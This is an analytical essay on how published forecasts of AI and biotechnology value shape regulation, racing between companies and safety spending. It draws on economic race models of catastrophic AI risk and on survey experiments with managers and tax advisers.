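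The association has also circulated two estimates that are hard to reconcile. Its newsletter repeated that the American bioeconomy produced nearly $960 billion in 2016, more than half of it (at least $480 billion) outside medicine. The later study with Kearney estimated the current direct impact outside health care at about $210 billion. The definitions must differ a great deal. Lobbyists can use the larger figure to show that the industry is important and the smaller one to show how much it could grow.

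### Britain and the European Union

When the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that fully embracing AI could raise Britain's annual productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points. The government translated this into gains averaging up to £47 billion a year over a decade. The 1.5-point figure is about two and a half times the top of McKinsey's range for generative AI.

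The government's £47 billion is roughly the average new gain added each year, on top of the gains from earlier years. An extra 1.5 percent of GDP is a little over £40 billion in the first year. After ten years, the economy would be about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, which is more than £400 billion a year. Readers could easily mistake the £47 billion for the whole annual benefit, and so underestimate the benefit in the tenth year about ninefold.

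The plan's 50 recommendations included a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI research by 2030 and special zones where data centres would get planning permission faster. Regulators would have to report each year on how they had helped AI-driven growth. The plan also called for continued support for the government's AI Safety Institute. Ministers had commissioned the plan in July 2024 to find ways of using AI for growth, so they had already chosen its direction. A forecast of £10 billion would have attracted less attention, but the zones and the extra computing capacity would probably have been in the plan anyway. The annual reports matter more for safety, because they give regulators a reason to avoid decisions that slow a product down.

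In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying some duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, by up to 16 months. The duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to high-risk uses like software that screens job applicants. The Commission estimated that the wider package of changes to digital rules would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, a kind of figure that is much easier to estimate than the future value of AI.

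The Commission's main stated reason for the postponement was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready. Dozens of European chief executives had also already asked in July for a two-year pause, which the Commission initially refused. The postponement is one of the clearest cases of a government delaying required safety work, but the missing standards and the pressure from companies explain it better than any forecast of economic potential.

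The EU's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would shorten the approval process for clinical trials and extend some companies' protection from competitors. It would also require checks on the sale of biological products that could be misused, such as certain synthetic DNA. Like American officials before it, the Commission argued mostly on grounds of competitiveness, but it still included safety rules in the same bill.

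### A government that warned of a bubble

Governments sometimes try to calm enthusiasm about a technology. In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokeswoman for China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots. More than 150 Chinese companies were making them, and over half were start-ups or had come from other industries. Li said the market could fill with nearly identical products, which would leave less room for research.

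Chinese officials had encouraged the industry. Earlier that year the same agency had announced a state-backed venture fund for robotics, AI and other advanced technologies, which it expected to attract about 1 trillion yuan. Cities and provinces then supported their own robot makers, and the planners began to worry about duplicated effort. Their warning was about wasted money, not robots injuring people. It doesn't seem to have slowed production much, since Morgan Stanley more than tripled its forecast of China's 2026 humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026.

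### The cost of delay

Forecasts of economic potential have a legitimate use in regulation. If a safe product reaches the market a year late, people lose a year of its benefits, such as recoveries from illness or lower pesticide use. These losses are less visible than accidents, so a regulator who worries about blame may be too cautious. An estimate of the benefits helps to correct this.

Hodgson and colleagues collected American examples of how long approval can take. The developer of a salmon engineered to grow faster first applied to the Food and Drug Administration in 1995 and received approval in 2015. A rootworm-resistant corn seed went through three agencies between October 2013 and June 2017. A virus-resistant papaya needed only 19 months, from February 1996 to September 1997. Developers' work accounts for some of the time, and the first product of its kind is usually the slowest,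 but the salmon's 20-year wait suggests that some delays add little safety.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the risk it reduces as well as the benefits it postpones. If a product would bring benefits of $100 million a year, one more year of testing costs about $100 million. The testing is worth that cost if it cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by more than one percentage point. Officials often have a published estimate of the benefits but none of the risk, because the trillion-dollar totals don't subtract losses from accidents. Busy officials may treat the missing number as zero instead of asking for it.

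Sector totals also overstate the cost of a single rule. A slow agency delays only the products waiting for its decision, and quicker approval does not help a company that cannot manufacture at scale. According to BCG, manufacturing problems of this kind are a more common reason for failure than slow approval.

Lighter rules could even reduce the benefits. Much of biotechnology's potential depends on public acceptance, and an accident with one product could turn people against others. McKinsey wrote that regulation had followed innovation in past waves of technology, but that in biology there was "a strong argument for a proactive approach". Berninger used McKinsey's estimates to call for rules that "facilitate" the fast pace of science, although he also wanted regulators to manage the risks.

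Speed and care conflict less when agencies have enough staff. Hodgson and colleagues asked Congress to increase funding for the agencies that regulate biotechnology so they could work faster while still protecting health and the environment, and develop tests for unfamiliar products. More reviewers can clear a backlog without skipping tests, and large forecast benefits make the extra funding easier to justify.

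## What economic theory predicts

Economic theory can help answer two questions about how published forecasts affect safety decisions: whether publishing a forecast changes the outcome, and how rivals behave once they expect a large prize.

### When a forecast changes its own outcome

A forecast about people can change what they do. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) describes a sound bank that fails because a rumour that it is about to fail leads depositors to withdraw their money. He defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In a footnote he names the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. An example would be a warning of accidents that persuades companies to prevent them.

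A published forecast can be correct even if publishing it changes the outcome, as Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed in *The Predictability of Social Events*. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains their argument. The outcome depends on the forecast P, so it can be written R(P), and a forecast is correct if R(P) = P. At least one correct forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and bounded, meaning that the outcome stays within fixed limits.

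Suppose an industry would earn $100 billion a year by 2030 if nobody published a forecast. Investors believe what they read, and each dollar of forecast revenue attracts enough investment to add 60 cents of actual revenue. If the published forecast is P billion dollars a year, actual revenue will be 100 + 0.6P billion dollars a year.

| Published forecast | Revenue that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|
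| $100 billion | $160 billion | 38% too low |
| $250 billion | $250 billion | None |
| $1,000 billion | $700 billion | 43% too high |

The $1 trillion forecast is wrong, yet it makes the industry seven times larger than it would have been without a forecast. A forecast can therefore strongly influence an industry without coming true. Forecasts of every size would come true only if each forecast dollar produced a dollar of revenue and the industry had no revenue without a forecast. Bank runs work roughly this way, but customers keep buying robots only if the robots do the job.

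A forecast defeats itself if people respond to it in ways that make it wrong. Suppose that makers of humanoid robots would earn $10,000 per robot if nobody published a forecast, and that each dollar of forecast profit attracts enough new makers to cut the actual profit by 50 cents. A forecast of $10,000 then leads to a profit of $5,000, and the only correct forecast is $6,667. If the response changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. This would happen if any forecast of $8,000 or more brought in a hundred factories and cut the profit to $2,000, while any lower forecast brought in none and left the profit at $12,000.

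The forecaster must also know how many people will believe the forecast. If only half of the investors in the revenue example believed it, each forecast dollar would add 30 cents and the correct forecast would be $143 billion instead of $250 billion. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, concluded that a correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

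Palacio-Vera's model separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. A company that buys computers because it fears falling behind is a tracker, and a start-up that avoids crowded markets is a hermit. Expectations tend to fulfil themselves in a group made up almost entirely of trackers. The AI boom probably contains more trackers than hermits, at least among the largest buyers. Merton warned that people who make self-fulfilling predictions will cite the outcome as proof that they were right from the start. Heavy spending on data centres after an optimistic forecast is therefore poor evidence that the forecast was correct.

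### A race between two companies

A small model can show whether believing in a large prize makes companies hurry. Two identical companies are developing the same product, and they choose speeds s₁ and s₂.

- **Chance of winning.** Company 1 wins with probability s₁ ÷ (s₁ + s₂), so equal speeds give equal chances.
- **Prize.** The winner receives V and the loser receives nothing.
- **Research cost.** Speed costs company 1 an amount ½cs₁², so doubling its speed quadruples its bill.
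- **Shared accident risk.** The chance of an accident is h × (s₁ + s₂). An accident destroys the prize, whichever company caused it.

Company 1's expected profit is the chance of no accident, times its chance of winning, times the prize, minus its research cost:

[1 − h(s₁ + s₂)] × s₁ ÷ (s₁ + s₂) × V − ½cs₁²

Multiplying this out gives V × s₁ ÷ (s₁ + s₂) − hVs₁ − ½cs₁². The company speeds up until a little more speed adds as much to its expected winnings as it costs. Since the companies are identical, they settle at the same speed s, where

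V ÷ 4s = hV + cs

The left side is the gain from a better chance of winning. On the right, hV is what the extra accident risk takes away and cs is the extra research spending. Dividing everything by V gives

1 ÷ 4s = h + cs ÷ V

A larger prize now affects speed only through the research cost, because it raises the reward for winning and the loss from an accident in the same proportion, and those two effects cancel. The companies still go faster, because the research cost shrinks relative to the prize. Once that cost is trivial, a larger prize no longer increases speed, which levels off at 1/(4h), where the chance of an accident is 50 percent.

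If accidents hurt only outsiders, however, the term h disappears from the equation, and speed keeps rising with the prize. Speed also depends on how much of the market is contested, meaning that it goes to whoever wins. If the companies split the rest evenly whoever wins, each has more to protect and less to gain by hurrying.

The table shows the chance of an accident, assuming each unit of speed adds half a percentage point of risk and running at speed s costs a company $0.2 billion × s².

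| Value of the market | Accident hurts only outsiders, winner takes all | Accident destroys the market, winner takes all | Accident destroys the market, half of it contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| $100 billion | 7.9% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| $1 trillion | 25% | 20% | 14% |
| $10 trillion | 79% | 38% | 26% |

Risk rises down every column, but in the last two it approaches ceilings of 50 percent and 33 percent. Risk also depends on who receives the gains. Suppose a new forecast doubles a $1 trillion winner-takes-all market that an accident would destroy. In this model, if the winner also takes the second trillion, the companies race faster and the chance of an accident rises from 20 to 25 percent. If the companies will share the second trillion equally however the race ends, they slow down and the chance falls to 17 percent.

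Both companies would be better off if both went slowly. In the $1 trillion winner-takes-all race, each expects to make about $326 billion. If both cut their speed to 1, each would expect $495 billion. But a company that did this alone would expect only $44 billion, because its rival would almost certainly win. Each company also ignores the risk it creates for others, called the hazard externality. In the model, each extra unit of speed makes the rival half a percentage point more likely to lose its even chance of $1 trillion, which costs the rival $2.5 billion on average.

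The model leaves out the benefits of getting the product sooner and the possibility that companies could reduce risk by spending more on safety instead of slowing down. Including these could change its conclusions.

### Where the older race models fit

*Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) analyses a race without accidents. Each company makes a single investment, and the first to succeed takes the prize. A larger investment makes early success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The condition for the best level of spending implies that a larger prize justifies spending more, as in the first column of the table.

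In this model, adding rivals leads each company to spend less, because it is less likely to win, yet the first discovery comes sooner. For example, one company with a success rate of 10 percent a year would need ten years on average. Two companies with rates of 8 percent each would together need a little over six years. They spend more than would be best for them jointly, since they duplicate each other's work, but the public gets the invention earlier.

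*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build a powerful AI that could itself cause a disaster. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system works without causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

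If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ ÷ (e × n), or zero if that is negative. The number of teams is n, the enmity between them is e, and μ is the range over which capability varies, so a higher μ means skill matters more relative to cutting corners. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60 percent.

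The teams become less safe as they learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25 percent if nobody knows any team's capability, 50 percent if each team knows only its own, and 52 percent if everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader who sees a close rival has a reason to cut safety.

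These formulas leave out the size of the prize because they always set the value of success to 1. A forecast of $10 trillion would matter only if it changed something else, most likely the enmity, e. Teams that come to believe the winner will take the whole market have more to lose from a rival's success, so e has much the same role as the contested share in the two-company race.

### Models from 2026

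*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts the total towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Beyond a critical market size (probably the number of companies), companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, perhaps because staying out wouldn't stop the others. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI forward, but its effect on the risk reverses at the same critical point. Money that forecasts attract to AI could therefore make AGI's arrival safer or more dangerous, depending on the industry's structure.

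Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about whether danger deters deployment. In this model, a catastrophe hits every player equally, and whoever deploys AGI first takes nearly everything. The loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. For example, if both options carry a 20 percent chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $1 trillion either way, and only the prize differs. Tan finds that a bigger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which companies deploy at an expected loss. Tan proposes either making the company that deploys legally liable or having companies agree to share the prize.

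The cancellation is exact only if holding back doesn't reduce the chance of catastrophe. If waiting lowered it from 20 to 15 percent, the player would save $250 billion on average, and a worse catastrophe would make waiting more attractive. It is reasonable for a company that could slow the whole frontier to assume that waiting lowers the risk, but less so for one of five rivals at the same level. Tan cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation can be stable when the cost of a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. They modelled the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating.

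### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan uses a numerical model of a race between three AI companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. The winner receives a commercial prize, but every company also has a valuable business to protect, and a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys everything.

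| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race for the prize, but each lab counts all the risk it creates | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| No race for the prize, but each lab counts only its third of the risk | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

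The common rule removes 69 percentage points of risk, mostly by ending the contest for the prize. Ending the contest accounts for 63 points, or 91 percent of the reduction, if it happens first, but only 39 percent if the labs are already counting all the risk. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted risk multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the risk it creates gives three times as much weight to every private reason to hurry, including the prize.

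Gan also expresses this as the reduction in risk that would persuade a lab to wait one more month. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points, of which 7.5 come from the contest, 0.5 from the hazard externality and 0.25 from ordinary impatience.

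Multiplying every sum of money in this model by ten would not change the labs' speed, because the payoffs include no research costs that would become small relative to a larger market. Speed does depend on the prize's share of the total value. When that share is a quarter, labs spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. When it is half, they spend 50 percent and the chance is 75 percent. When it is three quarters, they spend as much as they can and the chance is 81 percent.

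These figures are illustrative. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan ran the model at 25 percent instead, the contest explained 44 percent of the gap on average, less than the hazard externality did. More importantly, Gan assumed that racing labs would spend 50 percent on research and then adjusted the strength of the contest until they did. The model therefore can't show that the prize makes labs hurry, because the contest's share is whatever haste the other forces don't explain. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest produces the assumed 50 percent.

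The long delay under the common rule also depends on the model's assumption that researchers keep learning about safety at a steady rate while capability research has almost stopped, so each month of waiting makes later systems safer. If they could learn only from more advanced systems, waiting would improve safety much less. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out what customers lose when better products arrive four years later and the harm a catastrophe does to everyone else.

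If only one lab adopts the common rule's research share, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the full rule. If every lab has to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it may reduce risk without slowing the race.

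### When rivals can slow down together

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge sets a threshold that rises at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold, and the danger grows as it moves further above it. A disaster ends both companies' profits. The companies can "race" at top speed or "pace" by advancing together along the threshold.

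Whether they race or pace depends on the level of risk, and an example with a constant risk above the threshold shows how. Suppose a year at top speed raises a company's own profits by about 10 percent and lowers its rival's by about 6 percent, and safety advances at half of top speed. The model then gives three outcomes:

- If the hazard above the threshold is less than 2 percent a year, the companies race.
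- Between 2 and 5 percent, either racing or pacing can last.
- Above 5 percent, pacing can last and permanent racing can't.

The lower cutoff is (1 − 0.5) × (10% − 6%) = 2%, and the upper one is (1 − 0.5) × 10% = 5%. Between the two, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, as in Merton's bank. Both companies would earn more by pacing, but a company that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. A forecast that a race is inevitable could therefore help cause one, even if it contained no dollar figure.

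Forecasts of value can also matter, though again not through their size alone. Multiplying all profits by ten leaves the cutoffs unchanged. But if a forecast persuades both companies that a year of progress will raise profits by 14 percent instead of 10, the cutoffs rise to 4 and 7 percent. At a hazard of 3 percent, companies that could previously have paced will now race.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies often have stronger systems in their laboratories than on sale, and Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay before a rival can see a company's latest systems. A longer delay lets a company that breaks the arrangement build a larger lead before the other responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues find the opposite, that knowledge of rivals' capabilities raises the danger, because the teams in their model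 act once and can't respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can punish a rival who speeds up.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Tan about the effect of fear of disaster. In their model, a higher risk makes restraint easier because a leader that pauses reduces the danger, and the follower has its own reason to stop at the threshold. They assume that both companies know where the threshold is, but nobody knows this for advanced AI.

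### Markets that reward safety

Competition can also push companies to take more care, as in Tsoy's model of rival businesses that buy AI from one supplier. A business that makes its AI safer pays for fewer accidents, so its costs fall and it takes customers from its rivals.

Tsoy's formulas illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose two travel agencies sell nearly interchangeable trips, and each trip costs them half the most that any customer would pay. If one agency uses a safer chatbot to cut its costs by a tenth, its profits rise by 40 percent and its rival's fall by 16 percent. If both do, each agency's profits rise by 21 percent. Each agency therefore has a stronger reason to invest when deciding alone than the two would have if they decided jointly. Competition makes companies hurry in a race model, but here it makes them careful because customers, or at least the agencies, can see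 the benefit of care.

A larger market should raise safety spending in this setting, but less than proportionally. In a simple case of Tsoy's cost formula, the accident rate halves each time the amount of safety training data doubles. When the market grows tenfold, the cheapest combination of accidents and training uses about 3.2 times as much data. Each customer's risk of an accident then falls by a factor of about 3.2, but there are ten times as many customers, so total accidents rise about 3.2 times. A company could therefore truthfully report record safety spending and a record low accident rate while total harm tripled.

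The supplier may still invest too little. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard raises investment, although a strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. In an earlier model that Tsoy cites, weak rules could backfire, so this result depends on how a model represents competition.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, where customers have much less influence. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's own customers from those that hurt other people. Markets and courts together encourage care fairly well for small accidents involving customers, but less well for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, partly because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, other people bear nine tenths of the loss.

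A large forecast could help a little here. If investors' optimism raises the company's value to $1 trillion, the company has ten times as much to lose in a lawsuit. But this works only if a court can hold the company responsible and enough of its value survives the disaster to pay the damages. If that value is based on future AI sales, too little of it would probably survive. Trout recommends requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer. He works for a company that insures AI, but he says it did not fund the research.

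### Large gains against large risks

Economists use race models to explain what companies will do, but some have also asked how fast society should want the technology to arrive. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, whom Tsoy cites, study the best rate of adoption when people don't yet fully know the risks.

The value of waiting to learn about a technology's risks can rise as its expected benefits grow. Suppose a technology is worth $100 billion a year but has a 10 percent chance of doing $2 trillion in lasting damage, and a one-year trial would reveal whether it will. Waiting for the trial costs $100 billion in lost benefits and avoids an expected loss of $200 billion, a net gain of $100 billion. If both the benefits and the possible damage double, the net gain doubles to $200 billion. A larger forecast favours speed only if the possible harm grows more slowly than the benefit.

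According to a student thesis by Currie, Charles Jones studies how a benevolent planner would trade extra economic growth against existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something similarly final. The planner's choice depends heavily on how much people value becoming much richer.

The next table shows the largest one-off chance of losing everything that would be worth accepting for a given increase in income or profit. The first column is for a company that cares only about expected profit and would lose only its present business. The other two are for societies where a year of life is worth six times a year's spending. Each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing in one society, and half as much as the previous doubling in the other.

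| Gain if all goes well | Company | Society, each doubling worth the same | Society, each doubling worth half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times | 90% | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times | 99% | 43% | 14% |

In the last column, a forecast ten times larger raises the acceptable risk only from 13 to 14 percent. People who are already ten times richer have little use for more money, but they would lose just as much by dying. A trillion-dollar forecast therefore doesn't help a government much in deciding how much existential risk to accept unless the government also has a view on what the extra income is worth. Medical benefits are different, because extra years of healthy life don't lose their value as people get richer. If AI would prevent many deaths, delay would also lead to deaths, and the acceptable risk could be much higher.

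### What data could settle the disagreements

The models differ most on the effects of a larger forecast. In the two-company race, it makes companies hurry because research becomes relatively cheap. In Gan's model, it doesn't change speed unless the contested share also rises. In Tsoy's, it increases safety spending. To choose between the models, researchers would need a case where expected sales rose for a reason unrelated to the technology, with separate measures of speed, safety spending and the leader's share of the new market. Laboratory games can vary the prize and the contested share directly, though with small stakes.

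The advantage of being early may be the easiest quantity to measure. Gan's calibration implies that a lab with a one-year lead over two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. Sales records could show how much business a company gains when it releases a better AI model, and how much it keeps after rivals catch up. If customers switch back within weeks, the contested prize is smaller than the race models assume. Long contracts or software that is hard to replace would make the prize larger.

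Evidence on how rivals respond to a delay would help distinguish Tan's model from Fudenberg and Koh's. When one company postpones a release for safety reasons, its competitors may hurry to release their own systems, ignore the delay, or delay too. Public release dates are poor evidence of these responses because a company can postpone a launch and keep developing the system in private. Records of the computing power used for research would be much better, but companies rarely publish them.

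The value of delay is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe a catastrophe rate for systems that don't exist yet. Researchers could measure whether an extra month of testing reveals serious faults, whether the number found falls quickly, and whether safety methods developed on one model work on the next. If an extra month rarely reveals serious faults, both the common rule and the case for pacing are weaker. If faults keep turning up at the same rate, a month's delay is worth much more, and the contest between companies has to be stronger to explain why they don't delay.

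## What experiments show

Most of the experiments on AI showed a number to a random group of managers at companies that might buy the technology, then asked what they planned to do with it. These experiments test only the early steps, whether a published number changes beliefs and whether those beliefs change plans. Only one experiment made people choose between speed and safety, and it was a game with small stakes.

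### A video about trillions of dollars

In November 2025 Merritt and colleagues tested whether the best-known forecasts make managers keener on AI. Of the roughly 2,000 managers, 30 percent watched a video about productivity, which began with three studies in which AI made programmers, writers and customer-service staff faster. The narrator then gave Goldman Sachs's prediction that AI could add $7 trillion to global GDP over a decade and McKinsey's range of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. The narrator called McKinsey's range a forecast, although McKinsey had published it as economic potential. The video ended by suggesting that adopting AI now could make the manager's team among the most competitive.

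Another 30 percent watched a video about job losses with the same narrator and format. It also cited a Goldman Sachs figure that AI could expose about 300 million jobs to automation, and the narrator ended by warning that adopting AI could eliminate jobs on the manager's own team. The remaining 40 percent watched a video of neutral facts about AI companies, such as where they are headquartered.

The managers then rated how likely they were to start, expand, slow or stop using AI, and whether they would argue for more of it at work. They also gave their plans for staff numbers. The table shows how much each video changed the average answer compared with the neutral group, in standard deviations, a measure of how much managers' answers vary. The brackets give the 95 percent confidence range.

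| Outcome | Productivity video | Job-loss video |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to adopt AI | +0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | −0.43 (−0.54 to −0.31) |
| Arguing for more AI | +0.11 (0.01 to 0.22) | −0.46 (−0.58 to −0.35) |
| Plans for staff numbers | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.21 (−0.31 to −0.10) |
| Arguing for hiring | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.05) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.11) |

The productivity video had no detectable effect on plans to adopt AI. It may have made managers slightly more willing to argue for AI, but that effect shrank when Merritt and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups. Their conclusion that they can rule out average effects above 0.2 is about right, but they can't rule out smaller ones. If the true effect on adoption plans were 0.1, a study of this size would detect it less than half of the time. The video also combined research findings with forecasts, so the study can't isolate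 the effect of the forecasts.

The job-loss video had a much larger effect. About two thirds of the managers who watched it scored below the neutral group's average on plans to adopt AI, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. They rated AI's benefits lower and its risks higher, and these two changes account for about 70 percent of the drop. The managers planned to employ fewer people as well as adopt less AI, so the warning did not lead them to replace staff with software. Some may have understated their plans to adopt AI to avoid looking callous right after hearing about unemployment. Even so, the result suggests that a forecast of harm can slow adoption more than a forecast of gains speeds it up. The video warned of harm to workers, and managers might respond differently to a warning about accidents or misuse.

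Merritt and colleagues think the productivity video did so little because most managers were already convinced. Over 70 percent felt positive about AI beforehand, and about three quarters said their teams used it at least a few times a week. The video raised managers' willingness to argue for AI by around 0.2 on teams that used AI less than daily, but had no effect on teams that used it every day.

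That difference is weaker evidence about managers unfamiliar with AI than it seems. The less-than-daily group made up 61 percent of the sample, and more than half of that group were on teams that used AI several times a week. Merritt and colleagues also compared many pairs of subgroups, and some pairs will differ by chance. Managers new to AI could respond more strongly, but managers who join online survey panels are probably more used to digital tools than most managers.

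### Employers who had guessed too low

German tax advisers responded more strongly to a figure about their own profession. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) emailed everyone on the official register, at more than 80,000 addresses, and analysed 1,736 responses. Most respondents were self-employed, and the median firm had nine employees.

Each adviser first guessed what share of the main tasks in each of four tax jobs a computer could already do. Three quarters of them then saw an animation that compared some or all of their guesses with estimates from the research institute of Germany's employment agency. The institute's estimates were 100 percent for tax clerks, 80 percent for certified tax assistants, 62 percent for tax advisers and 57 percent for auditors. The remaining quarter saw only their own guesses.

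Nearly all respondents had guessed too low (99 percent for clerks and 89 percent for auditors, for example). Advisers who saw all four estimates raised their own by about 13 percentage points for clerks and 9 points for advisers. Brüll and colleagues then used only the changes in belief caused by random assignment to calculate how much a change of that size altered the firms' plans.

| Outcome | Without the estimates | Change |
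|---|---|---|
| Plan to adopt AI tools | 71% | +9.4 points |
| See automation as an opportunity | 72% | +5.4 points |
| Expected growth in profit | 10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Expected growth in revenue | 12.2% | +1.6 points |
| Expected growth in wages | 6.3% | +0.3 points |
| Planned hiring and firing | 13.6% and 23.1% of staff | No significant change |

The animation contained no figures about money. The advisers concluded on their own that if software could do more of the work, their firms could serve more clients and earn more. (A government schedule fixes many of their prices.) This is good evidence that an estimate of potential can raise the returns firms expect. The advisers seem to have understood that the institute's figures, like McKinsey's, describe what is technically feasible, since they planned to buy more software but not to dismiss the clerks whose work it could supposedly do.

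Brüll and colleagues also checked job advertisements between April and August 2025. Firms shown the estimates were 0.15 percentage points more likely to advertise, with a range from 0.19 points less to 0.50 points more. The researchers say this excludes even moderate effects. But only 1.3 percent of firms advertised at all, so the top of the range would be an increase of more than a third. Clerks were also scarce, with more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed clerk in 2023, which gave employers a reason to keep the ones they had.

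The study has little evidence on whether the plans to adopt AI became purchases. Among advisers who had never heard of AI tools for tax work, 81 percent of those not shown the estimates asked for a link to more information. Seeing the estimates raised that share by 2.4 percentage points.

### Why the results differ

The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks. A rise of 9.4 points from 71 percent is about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with Merritt's estimate of 0.03 and an upper limit of 0.14. The two groups also answered different questions, as the advisers said whether they planned to adopt AI, while the managers rated several possible actions.

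Prior beliefs probably explain much of the remaining gap, but general enthusiasm for AI can't. Before seeing any estimates, about 72 percent of Merritt's managers expected their teams to use more AI, and 71 percent of the tax firms in the comparison group planned to adopt it. The estimate contradicted a specific guess the advisers had just made, whereas Merritt and colleagues did not ask managers to guess the worldwide gain first. After the productivity video, managers rated AI's benefits much as the neutral group did, so the video seems to have failed to change their beliefs in the first place.

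Specific estimates are also more useful to managers than economy-wide ones. An adviser who learns that software could do 80 percent of an assistant's tasks knows where to start, while a manager with eight staff can't do much with a forecast that AI might add $4.4 trillion to the world economy. Merritt and colleagues suggest that information about productivity may have to become more specific to change managers' decisions.

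The two groups also had different powers. Most of the advisers ran their own practices and would keep any extra profit. Among Merritt's managers, only a quarter said that their team made most or all of the decisions about new technology. Showing both numbers to both groups would separate these explanations, but neither study did so.

Merritt's result is harder to apply to the start of the AI boom because the McKinsey and Goldman Sachs figures were more than two years old when the managers saw them, and many managers had probably heard something similar. The figures could have had a larger effect in 2023, when they were new. The experiment is better evidence that repeating a famous forecast has little effect than that the forecast had little effect when it was new.

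### News about competitors

A company may respond to what its rivals do even if it ignores the forecasts. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) tested this in a Bank of Italy survey of around 3,000 companies. They asked each company what share of similar businesses used AI or robots, then told a random half the actual share from the previous year's survey. Companies that did not receive the figure guessed about 25 percentage points too low on average.

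The information raised the share of companies that planned to use robots by 2027 by 6.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 38 percent. It had no significant effect on plans for AI, though Cullen and colleagues can't rule out a modest one. About half of the companies already intended to use AI. The researchers gave companies a single figure for both technologies, so a company could not tell whether its rivals had adopted robots or AI.

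Cullen and colleagues estimate that when a company expects one percentage point more of its rivals to adopt robots, it becomes 0.7 points more likely to plan to adopt them itself. If every company could see the others' plans and reacted in the same way, an initial one-point rise in planned adoption would eventually grow to about 3.4 points, or 1 ÷ (1 − 0.704). A forecast of rapid adoption could then be partly self-fulfilling. This depends on companies carrying out their plans, which the researchers have not yet checked.

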